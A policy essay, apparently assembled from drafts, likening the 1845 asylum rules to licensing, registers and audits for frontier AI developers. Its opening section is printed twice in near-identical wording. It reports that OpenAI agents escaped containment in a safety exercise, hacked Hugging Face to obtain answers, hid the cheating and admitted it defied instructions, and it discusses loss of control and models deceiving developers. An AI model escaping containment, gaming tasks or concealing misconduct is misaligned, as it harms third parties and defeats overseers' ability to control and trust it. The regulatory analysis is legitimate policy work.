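# The 1845 asylum rules as a model for licensing organisations that train frontier AI

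## What the 1845 law asked of asylums, and what training a frontier model involves

The Lunacy Act 1845 created a national inspectorate, the Commissioners in Lunacy, for the asylums of England and Wales. Its section 42 is known for requiring an institution to register with the Commissioners, keep written regulations and have a resident doctor. Governments now face a loosely similar problem with frontier AI. A few mostly private organisations train the most capable systems, and their work could hurt people who have no say in it and is not easy for outsiders to inspect. Some people want governments to license these organisations, others would settle for a register and published safety rules, and others oppose both. None of them seems to have proposed the 1845 Act as a model, but it is a useful comparison because it combined a register, written rules and a resident expert in one scheme and stayed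 in force, with amendments, until 1890.

### The three duties and the hospitals they bound

In *Bureaucracy and Mental Illness*, a history of the Commissioners, Mellett (1981) applies the section 42 duties only to hospitals that received lunatics (the legal term of the time), whereas brief accounts usually apply them to asylums in general. Each hospital needed printed regulations, a resident medical officer and an entry on the Commissioners' register. "Hospital" here meant a charitable institution, as opposed to a private madhouse or a county asylum for the poor. Mellett cites section 43 for registration, so the duties were probably split between the two sections, and "section 42" is a convenient label for the set.

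That makes it a small provision. *Chapters in the History of the Insane* (Tuke, 1882) reprints the official count of 20,893 known lunatics on 1 January 1844. Bethlem and St Luke's, the two old London hospitals, held 563 of them, and nine other public hospitals held 879. Even counting Bethlem, which the Act exempted, these hospitals held only about 7 per cent of all known lunatics and 13 per cent of those in an institution for the insane.

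Mellett's phrase "resident medical officer" is broader than "physician". English medicine then had separate branches for physicians, surgeons and apothecaries, and under his wording a surgeon or an apothecary could have held the post. His summary also includes no requirement for special knowledge of insanity.

The best guide to the 1845 law's penalties is the Act that replaced it. Under the Irish Statute Book's *Lunacy Act, 1890*, a hospital had to print its regulations, send the Commissioners a copy and hang another in the visitors' room. If it did not, the superintendent was personally liable to a fine of up to £20. The 1845 figure may have differed. A journal article of the period, *Lunatic Asylums in Ireland*, mentions a penalty on any English asylum with fifty patients and no resident medical officer. That would be a broader rule than Mellett's, but the article is an attack on Irish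 practice and misdates the Act, so I would not rely on it.

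## What the 1845 law asked of asylums, and what training a frontier model involves

The Lunacy Act 1845 created a national inspectorate, the Commissioners in Lunacy, for the asylums of England and Wales. Its section 42 is known for requiring institutions to register with the Commissioners, keep written regulations and have a resident doctor. Governments now face a loosely similar problem with the organisations that train the most capable AI systems. A few organisations, mostly private, do work that outsiders cannot easily inspect and that could hurt people who have no say in it. Some people want governments to license these organisations, others would settle for a register and published safety rules, and others oppose both. None of them seems to have proposed the 1845 Act as a model, but it is a useful case because it combined a register, written rules and a resident expert in one scheme,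 and stayed in force, with amendments, until 1890.

### The three duties and the hospitals they bound

According to Mellett's history of the Commissioners, *Bureaucracy and Mental Illness* (1981), the section 42 duties applied to hospitals that received lunatics (the legal term of the time). Each hospital needed printed regulations, a resident medical officer and an entry on the Commissioners' register. "Hospital" here meant a charitable institution, as opposed to a private madhouse or an asylum that a county built for its poor. Brief accounts of section 42 usually apply it more broadly, to asylums in general. Mellett cites section 43 for registration, so the duties were probably split between two neighbouring sections, and "section 42" is a convenient label for the set.

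This provision covered few people. Tuke's *Chapters in the History of the Insane* (1882) reprints the official count for 1 January 1844, which recorded 20,893 known lunatics. Bethlem and St Luke's, the two old London hospitals, held 563 of them, and nine other public hospitals held 879. Even counting Bethlem, which the Act exempted, these hospitals held about 7 per cent of all known lunatics and 13 per cent of those in an institution for the insane.

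Mellett's phrase "resident medical officer" is broader than "physician". English medicine then had separate branches for physicians, surgeons and apothecaries, and on his wording a surgeon or an apothecary would have qualified. His summary also does not mention any special knowledge of insanity.

The best guide to the 1845 law's penalties is the Act that replaced it. The *Lunacy Act, 1890*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, required a hospital to print its regulations, send the Commissioners a copy and hang another in the visitors' room. If it did not, the superintendent was personally liable to a fine of up to £20, though the 1845 figure may have differed. *Lunatic Asylums in Ireland*, a polemical journal article of the period, mentions a penalty on any English asylum with fifty patients and no resident medical officer. That rule would be broader than the one Mellett describes, but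 the article is weak evidence because it was an attack on Irish practice and puts the Act in the wrong year.

Registration in 1845 seems to have required hospitals to enrol rather than to seek permission. The Commissioners sent a circular to the medical superintendents of all the hospitals they knew to take lunatics and told them to register. Nothing in Mellett's account suggests that the Commissioners could refuse a hospital. By 1890 registration gave the authorities much more power. The later Act, in the Irish Statute Book, let them decide whether a hospital "ought to be registered", and a Secretary of State made the final decision. An accepted hospital got a provisional certificate for six months, and its managing committee had three months to draft regulations and submit them for approval.

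Nearly every hospital answered the 1845 circular. The military and naval hospitals did not, and it was doubtful whether the Act covered them. Guy's Hospital in London also resisted, arguing that its lunatics were incurable and so not under medical treatment, which left it with no medical officer who could apply. It had no regulations about lunatics either. In effect, Guy's used its failure to meet two of the duties as a reason not to meet the remaining one. The Commissioners eventually persuaded the hospital's President, a judge, to intervene, and Guy's wrote regulations and appointed a medical superintendent.

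Bethlem was more fully exempt. The exemption dates from the bill's passage through the House of Lords, according to *Bethlem Hospital*, a journal article of July 1852. It freed the hospital from visits and control by the Commissioners in Lunacy, who therefore needed an order from the Home Secretary to inspect it in 1851. Bethlem became subject to the lunacy laws in 1853, according to its Museum of the Mind.

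### Hospitals, licensed houses and county asylums

Most patients in institutions lived in places other than registered hospitals, under different authorities. The numbers below are again Tuke's for January 1844, and the powers are from the 1845 legislation.

| Kind of institution | Who ran it | Who allowed it to operate | Who inspected it | Number and patients, 1844 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered hospital | Governors of a charity | Commissioners, by registration | Commissioners | 9, with 879 patients (without Bethlem and St Luke's) |
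| Licensed house in London | Private owner | Commissioners, by licence | Commissioners | 37, with 1,827 patients |
| Licensed house elsewhere | Private owner | Local magistrates, by licence | Magistrates and Commissioners | 99, with 3,346 patients |
| County asylum | Committee of magistrates | Home Secretary, who approved plans and rules on the Commissioners' advice | The committee and the Commissioners | 15, with 4,400 patients |

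A licensed house was usually a business, and its owner had to apply for a licence before opening it. *The New Lunacy Act*, an article of October 1853, mentions that the 1845 law required a plan of the premises and an account of the applicant's position and qualifications. The Commissioners added their own questionnaire. According to Mellett, its topics included medical education, experience with the insane, moral character, financial position and the fees the applicant meant to charge.

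The requirements for written rules differed by type of institution. Hospitals had to have regulations and print them. County asylums sent theirs to the Home Secretary, and the Commissioners examined them first. For licensed houses, a new section let the Commissioners make regulations themselves, with a Secretary of State's approval, which the 1853 article describes as a great increase of power. So for the first eight years these profit-making houses, which held more patients than either the hospitals or the county asylums, had no rulebook from the national regulator. Under the new section, the regulator would write the rules and the houses would obey them, rather than having a duty to write their own. This difference matters for AI because developers currently write most of their own rules.

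### Why Parliament acted, and whom it appointed

The evidence for the Act came from a survey published in 1844 by an earlier London board, the Metropolitan Commissioners in Lunacy. Tuke quotes some of its findings. In one asylum the staff kept unruly patients fastened into heavy chairs, and one, a woman, was naked on both days of the visit. In another, five men sat quietly in leg-locks, two of them also in iron handcuffs and fetters. Elsewhere three women spent their days in a cell eight feet by four with no glass in the window, and slept in two dark cells whose only opening was a grate over the door. Twenty-one counties had no asylum, and Mellett says profiteering was widespread in private ones. Licensing already existed. *Remarks on a Bill for Repealing the Act Relative to Lunatics*, a letter to a medical journal in 1814, describes a system in which local magistrates licensed madhouses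 outside London and a board of two magistrates and a physician inspected them. Mellett judges that by 1844 both practices had almost fallen out of use.

Reformers had argued for years that part-time local visitors were the problem. The board of 1828 had fifteen members: five magistrates, five private gentlemen and five physicians. Its early reports ran to about six pages and were mostly favourable to the madhouse owners. The Act of 1845, the work of Lord Ashley (later Earl of Shaftesbury), replaced the board with a smaller and more professional body. Three doctors and three lawyers received salaries of £1,500 a year plus travelling expenses, enough to make up for the private practice they gave up. Up to five unpaid members could join them, and Ashley was permanent chairman. The office rules required at least one physician and one barrister at each weekly meeting. A secretary and a handful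 of clerks did the paperwork.

This was a tiny staff for 949 institutions, including workhouses and gaols, and its members' expertise varied. All six of the first salaried Commissioners came from the old board. Of the sixteen doctors who served up to 1900, Mellett counts nine who were appointed for their proven medical experience of insanity. The lawyers had less experience, unless they had first been the board's secretary. When William Frere, one of the lawyers, was appointed in 1878, he wrote to a specialist: "I know nothing about the subject. Send me your book."

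### What a training run is

The AI systems at issue are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is the process that sets those numbers. They start out random. The computers feed the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If it gave the true next token a probability *p*, its error, or loss, is −log *p*. That is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training software then works out, for each weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

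*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the step size. The run repeats this step over trillions of tokens. To keep lowering the loss, the network has to learn grammar, then facts, then much of what looks like reasoning. Developers choose the data, the network's size and the training method, but they do not program the abilities directly, and they find out what the model can do by testing it.

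The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetical operations it takes. As a rule of thumb, this is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A network of one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 operations, the threshold for a "frontier model" in several US legal texts. The run would take about 58 days on 50,000 specialised chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The chips sit in a data centre, the training site, which may belong to a cloud company rather than the developer, and a single run can be spread over several sites.

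A frontier developer is an organisation that trains, or has begun to train, a model of this size. Few organisations can afford to. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot also train very capable models, and publish the weights of many of them for anyone to download.

The main run, called pre-training, produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers next train it on examples of good answers, which is called fine-tuning. In the stage after that, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of a modern model's skill at programming, mathematics and long tasks comes from this stage, and so do many of its refusals of dangerous requests.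 Developers also test for dangerous abilities, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and often use it inside the company before releasing it. After release they keep updating it, and if the weights are public, other people can train it further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 counts the computing power used for later modifications towards its 10^26 threshold.

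Most of the harms that concern regulators would occur away from the training site. A model could give expert help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out serious cyberattacks with little human direction. Regulators also worry about loss of control, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend and evades attempts to correct or stop it. Theft makes all of these risks worse, because a thief who copies the file of finished weights gets the product of the whole training run without the developer's safeguards. The Californian law sets its threshold for a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

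### Registration, licence, permit and certification

People use these four words loosely, and in the AI debate a good deal hangs on which one they mean.

Registration is a duty to give an authority one's name and particulars. Anyone who opens a café in England must register it with the local council, which cannot refuse. Other registers do allow refusal, as the hospital register did by 1890. A licence, such as a driving licence, is permission that a person or organisation must get before starting an activity, and that the authority can refuse, limit or take away. A permit is narrower and usually covers one project in one place, such as a house extension. Certification is a statement by a competent body that a person, product or process meets a standard, and it need not be compulsory. For example, a farm needs an organic certificate only if it wants to sell its vegetables as organic.

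The Victorian system used most of this range. Private madhouses needed a licence. Charitable hospitals had to register, and to do so they needed a rulebook and a doctor. Counties needed approval for their building plans, which was in effect a permit. Middlesex failed to get this approval when it first tried to add asylum space, because the Commissioners thought the site was too close to Hanwell, an asylum they already considered too big.

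If hospitals became safer under the 1845 Act, it is unclear which of the three duties was responsible: registering, having written rules or having a resident doctor. Registration helps inspectors find hospitals, but it protects patients only if inspectors visit and can act on what they find. Written rules might change how attendants behave, or might only give inspectors a standard to hold them to. A resident doctor could walk into a ward at night and order the staff to take a patient out of irons, but this depends on the doctor being close by, knowing what good care looks like and having authority over the staff. An AI developer can easily register and publish rules. It is much less clear that anyone there can do what the resident doctor did, because the people at risk are mostly outside the organisation and the danger may appear only after the model has left it.

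## The case for licensing AI developers and their sites

People who want to license AI developers argue that a model can cause harm during training or internal use, well before it leaves the organisation that made it, and that punishing a company after a catastrophe is too late. They therefore think a regulator needs the power to refuse permission before training starts.

### Why permission should come before training

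Theft is the simplest example of a harm that can occur before a model is released. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, imagines a rival country stealing a frontier model from the poorly secured data centre that trained it. A rule about public release would not help, because the thief can take the model before then. Smith concludes that regulators need some control over the hardware and the training as well as the release.

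Accidents can also happen inside a developer. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the main American licensing bill in September 2026, cite a case at OpenAI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that it went against their supervisors' instructions.

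The case is good evidence that internal testing can hurt outsiders. It is weaker evidence for licensing, since a licensed developer could have run the same exercise and made the same mistake. A licence would have helped only if it set conditions on how developers isolate agents during tests, and if somebody checked that developers met them.

The argument that legal penalties come too late is partly that a court cannot take more than a company has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it has too little reason to spend money on safety. Prison sentences might frighten executives more than damages do, but they also come after the harm. Some supporters of the bill fear human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue or prosecute.

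This argument is much weaker for smaller harms. If the worst plausible accident would cost less than the developer is worth, the developer can pay the damages, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a reason to be careful. The strength of the argument therefore depends a lot on how bad one thinks the worst accident could be.

The rest of the case is about leverage. Sanders argues that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules" (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Casar made a similar point to reporters about voluntary commitments that companies base on their own tolerance for risk, saying this "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

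A licence also requires a company to show that its plans are safe, whereas a regulator that can only issue fines must show that the company did something wrong. Because domestic rivals need the same permission, a careful company loses less ground to them by waiting. The Commissioners in Lunacy apparently lacked licensing power over hospitals, and had to rely on persuasion when Guy's Hospital resisted registration.

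Still, a regulator can have leverage without the power to refuse a licence. Parliament or Congress could let officials inspect a developer and order it to stop. Under licensing, however, training cannot start until the regulator approves it. That protects the public if the regulator is slow to notice danger, but it also lets a slow regulator delay safe work.

### The 2023 proposals and what came of them

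Licensing had some mainstream support in 2023. In July of that year, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, research institutes and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They worried that dangerous abilities could appear in a model without warning, that developers could not reliably prevent misuse after release, and that copies could spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of making developers comply. Licensing was one option for enforcement, and another was to give a supervisory authority the power to punish breaches.

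Two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, went further that September. Their framework would require companies developing advanced general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. Licences would depend on risk management, testing before release and incident reporting.

Congress did not enact the framework. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was lighter. It imposed reporting requirements for next-generation models and large computing clusters but no duty to ask permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model bill for a new regulator, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi lists the bill's main provisions, including hardware monitoring, criminal liability and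 emergency powers against imminent threats.

By 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal had moved from proposing licences to proposing tests. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme for testing before putting them on the market. Testing has one clear advantage over a licence to train, because officials have an actual model to examine. But it does not deal with theft or accidents during training, which were the reasons for requiring a licence before training began.

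### How a training licence could work

Smith uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how a full system might look. Microsoft, which owned the computers, would need a licence for each high-performance data centre where it wanted to allow training. OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a frontier model in one of those approved centres. After training the model, it would apply for a second licence to deploy it.

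Under a simpler scheme, a government could issue one licence before development starts, with duties that last through training and release. Another simple option is to license only deployment, but refuse any model whose developer had not trained it safely. The regulator would then not have to judge plans, and developers would have a strong reason to train safely because they might lose their whole investment. But the regulator would see the evidence only after the training run, when a thief could already have the weights. It would also face heavy pressure to approve a model that had cost billions of dollars.

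Most of Smith's conditions concern security and testing. Developers would train in secure facilities on secure hardware, limit access to the weights, and run programmes to catch disloyal or careless staff. They would test for dangerous abilities at regular intervals during training, before release, and continuously afterwards. Testing would include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. After release, developers would monitor what users ask and what the model answers.

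Smith concedes that the science of testing is very young and that even leading developers discover new abilities in their models after release. A licence to train faces a more basic difficulty, because the model does not exist yet. An official can judge only the developer's plan, security, past conduct and results from earlier models. A training licence is therefore mostly a judgement about the organisation, similar to the one the Commissioners made when they questioned applicants for madhouse licences.

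Smith does not set out grounds for withdrawing a licence, but his conditions suggest some, such as a serious security failure, skipped tests or a dangerous ability that the developer cannot remove. Withdrawal would restrict an AI developer less than it restricted a madhouse, because the developer would still have the model's weights and may have published copies. A madhouse without a licence could not lawfully keep patients, and its building was easy to find.

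Smith considers two departments as possible regulators: Commerce, which had experience with AI testing and chip exports, and Energy, which has national laboratories and knows how to handle nuclear secrets. A new agency could also do the job. Any of them would need its own machine-learning and security experts, enough money and computing power to run experiments, and the ability to react quickly. In early 2024 Smith thought the federal government lacked this expertise. He also warned that overly complex rules could entrench a few powerful companies, an objection that opponents of licensing make much more forcefully.

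### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI that surpasses people across most tasks), has suggested specific figures for a system of this kind. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences for the United States.

A developer would need a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several US legal texts. The 50,000-chip run described earlier would pass the licensing threshold in under six days. Applicants would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that became too dangerous.

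Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if they operated above 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. At the speed assumed in the same example, about 250 chips would reach this limit, and a site that size would need more than three years to complete a run of 10^25 operations. The low limit makes more sense as a precaution against developers splitting a run across sites. A developer that wanted to finish such a run in 100 days on unlicensed sites would need about twelve of them, each just below the limit. However, the regulator would have to license many data centres that could never train a frontier model alone.

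Businesses that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence and would declare each product's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if a product closely resembled an existing one and added no significant abilities. Without automatic approval, the regulator could face a huge number of licence requests for fairly ordinary products.

ControlAI would also ban some systems outright, even below the thresholds. These include superintelligence, systems that break out of their designated environment, and systems without a robust argument that they will not use dangerous abilities. Another ban covers AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Read strictly, this ban would stop a developer from using one model to write code for the next.

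The international edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is clearer about punishment. If a developer broke one of the bans, the regulator could take away its licences, delete its systems and seek a criminal prosecution. Deletion would partly solve the problem of the leftover weights, provided nobody had copied them.

The American regulator would be a commission whose members the President nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than half plus one from either party. Industry fees could pay for it. The Lunacy Commission divided its salaried seats between doctors and lawyers, whereas ControlAI would divide the top seats between political parties and put the experts on separate boards. One of these boards would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

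More recently ControlAI has concentrated on bans. It drafted a British private member's bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban superintelligence, monitor and limit the steps that lead to it, and punish offenders with fines or prison. The article describes no licence for ordinary frontier training. Private member's bills very rarely become law.

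### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, set up a licensing system, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce both. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Stan describes the first part of the definition more narrowly, as AI that beats people in most domains or tasks. The difference matters because a ban on AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks might cover models that companies already sell.

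Work on other advanced systems would stop at once. Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, the same as ControlAI's, and that the pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The length of the pause would therefore depend on the government. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who disliked the pause would have a reason to fill them with people who would write weak rules. Existing hospitals carried on while they registered under the 1845 Act, so it did not create this problem.

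After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan. Roll Call adds that developers would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Together, these accounts suggest a licence for the company, a review of each project before it starts and a permit for each release. In their vaguer one-page summary, the sponsors promise "model review processes" and monitoring at all stages but do not mention charters.

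Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that developers would have to give the head of the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The department could also adjust the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology changed. If this is right, the regulator could inspect much more than a developer's paperwork.

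The press accounts differ on how the bill would treat warning signs such as a model's ability to deceive people, help design weapons or modify its own functions. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would ban systems with these "precursor characteristics". Stan describes self-modification as something the department would watch for. The sponsors' summary refers to supervising the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a developer could sometimes fix a model and keep it.

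A company that violated the bans or the pause would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Wilkins also mentions banning individual employees from the industry for ten years. A regulator might hesitate to dissolve a company whose models many hospitals and banks relied on, so the power to refuse a charter or a single release could matter more in practice.

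Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff. Others who worry about superintelligence were less enthusiastic. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause could begin before one was reached.

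In September the bill, H.R. 10538, seemed unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. The Democrats then won the November elections, and on 11 November Wilkins described the bill as gaining support, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also promoting it, but he was unsure whether moderate Democrats would vote for it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump, who opposes government control of AI and describes AI as a race with China, could veto the bill.

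### How these designs compare with section 42

All of these designs require more than the hospital register of 1845 did, except that none of the accounts of them includes a post like the resident medical officer.

| Design | Who needs permission | Written rules or plans | Named responsible person | Does it license a place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital register, 1845 | The hospital, by registering | The hospital's own printed regulations | Resident medical officer | In effect, since the hospital was the place |
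| Smith | Data-centre owner, developer and deployer | Security and testing practices as licence conditions | None | Yes |
| ControlAI | Developers, data centres and businesses using models | Risk plan with shutdown procedures | None | Yes, above 10^17 operations a second |
| Sanders and Casar | Companies that build or sell advanced AI | Plan before development | None reported | No, but officials could enter data centres |

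The prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill make individuals answerable, but only for breaking the law. They do not let the public or the staff know in advance who must make sure the tests happen, or give that person the authority to stop a run. A legislator could add a publicly known post with that duty and authority to any of these designs as a condition of the licence. Without one, an executive and the engineers could blame each other after an accident.

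Licensing a place also means something different for AI. A hospital's governors were responsible for both the building and the patients' care, but in Smith's example Microsoft would hold the licence for the data centre and OpenAI the licence for the training. Each could meet its own conditions and still leave a danger that neither licence covered. Nuclear site licences are a closer model for a dangerous place than anything in the 1845 Act. Sanders has also tried to regulate data centres without licensing them. His bill of 25 March 2026 would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Congress, 2026). Existing data centres could go on training models under the bill.

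## The case for a register and published safety rules without a licence

A regulator that licenses training has to decide whether a run is safe before the model exists. Supporters of a lighter system doubt that anyone can make that judgement well yet. They would require developers to register with the government, publish safety rules, follow them and report accidents, but would let them start training without permission. American companies that sell shares to the public work under a similar arrangement. They must publish a prospectus describing their finances and risks, and can be severely punished for lying in it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission does not decide whether the shares are a good investment.

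### What a lighter law could achieve

With a register, officials know whom to call when something goes wrong and whom a future law would affect. Published rules let researchers, journalists and rival companies see what a developer has promised. A developer can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, but if the law requires it to follow its own safety framework, it has to pay a penalty for breaking the promise.

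This approach also gives developers a reason to promise less, because "appropriate testing" is a much harder commitment to break than two months of testing before each release. To prevent this, a law has to specify the minimum that the frameworks must contain or have an outsider judge whether they are good enough. Either way, somebody has to judge what is safe, though not necessarily before training starts.

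Lighter laws have also been easier to pass. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI, including six American state bills. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. The strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. This is good evidence of what legislators will accept, but it doesn't show that the laws make anyone safer, and a law that mostly copies existing practice may not change much.

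### New York's register

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The Act creates a register through section 1428 of the N.Y. General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file.

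The statement gives the developer's names, its main address, its New York offices, its owners and three contacts. A private company lists everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, and anyone who did in the previous five years. A public company lists only owners of 50 per cent or more, so it may well have no owners to list. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change or the model gets a new owner. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

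Section 1428 does not let the state office reject a complete statement because the office thinks a model is dangerous, even though "may not develop" sounds like the language of a licence. The hospital register of 1845 was similar in this respect.

Developers also pay a share of the cost of running the system. If one fails to file, pays late or gives false information, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing, and a late payer still owes its share on top of the fine. A year of fines would total $365,000, a small sum for a company that can afford a frontier training run. Developers probably have more to fear from bad publicity or from losing customers who do not want an unregistered supplier.

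### The federal register and whom it would miss

The main federal proposal follows New York's register closely. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, would make large developers file a statement every year with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Section 4(k) would bar them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current statement and a paid fee. The penalty would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

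That comes to $3.65 million a year. A developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years, so the fine would be at most about 1 per cent of its average yearly AI spending. But another provision lets the Attorney General seek an injunction and up to $1 million a day for violations of section 4 in general. If a court applied that provision to registration, staying off the register would be much harder.

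A developer counts as large only if it also had more than $50 million in revenue over the same three years. A start-up could therefore spend several billion dollars of investors' money on a model, sell nothing, and have no duty to register or publish a framework. Its model could still be stolen or escape control. The start-up would have to report serious incidents, but officials might not know it existed until it reported one.

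New developers also get at least 90 days to file after they first qualify as large developers. The example run of 10^26 operations in the opening section took about 58 days, so a new developer could finish a run like it before its first statement was due. The register would work better for established companies that train one model after another.

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This keeps the rules from gradually spreading to smaller companies. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

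### Written frameworks, audits and licensed verifiers

A large developer would have to publish and comply with a safety framework covering all its frontier models. The framework would explain which risk thresholds the developer uses, how it tests models against them, and how the results affect its decisions about release and internal use. It would also explain how the developer secures model weights, responds to incidents, and uses outside assessors. If the developer changed the framework significantly, it would have 30 days to publish its reasons.

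The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks by regulation, which should make it harder for organisations to rely on vague promises. This is stricter than the 1845 Act was with hospitals but looser than the 1890 Act, because nobody would have to approve each framework.

Every year an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its published safety framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor that wanted to be hired again would presumably have a reason to be lenient.

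A company can pass this kind of audit even if its promises were inadequate. Suppose its framework says that staff will ask a model 50 questions about biological weapons before release. The auditor checks that they asked all 50, but somebody else has to judge whether those questions would reveal a dangerous model.

The bill gives this job to independent verifiers for "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. It licenses the verifiers rather than the developers. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate.

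A verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. The bill does not oblige the developer to accept the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

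The verifier tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has an expected damage of $1 billion. If its expected benefits are $10 billion, it seems to pass, even though the people who would be hurt may not be the ones who benefit. A verifier could reasonably give disasters more weight than this calculation does, but the bill does not require it to.

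Verifiers would have mixed incentives. A verifier would have good reason to speak up, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended adequate corrections. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so carelessness alone would not make it liable for damages.

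The system also depends on an organisation applying for these licences. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with the capacity to take the work. If no suitable organisation applied, these developers would face only the yearly audit.

### Incident reports and emergency orders

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, would publish a report with the results of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. They could remove trade secrets and security details, but would have to explain the removals and give the Under Secretary the full version. Large developers would also send in a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from internal use of their models.

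Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe one had happened. These incidents include theft of the weights, loss of control of a model and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident would probably count as a loss of control. Officials would have heard about it quickly, but the report would not have protected Hugging Face. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) describes a push by Representative Suhas Subramanyam to add containment rules because of that incident.

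For more urgent cases, section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

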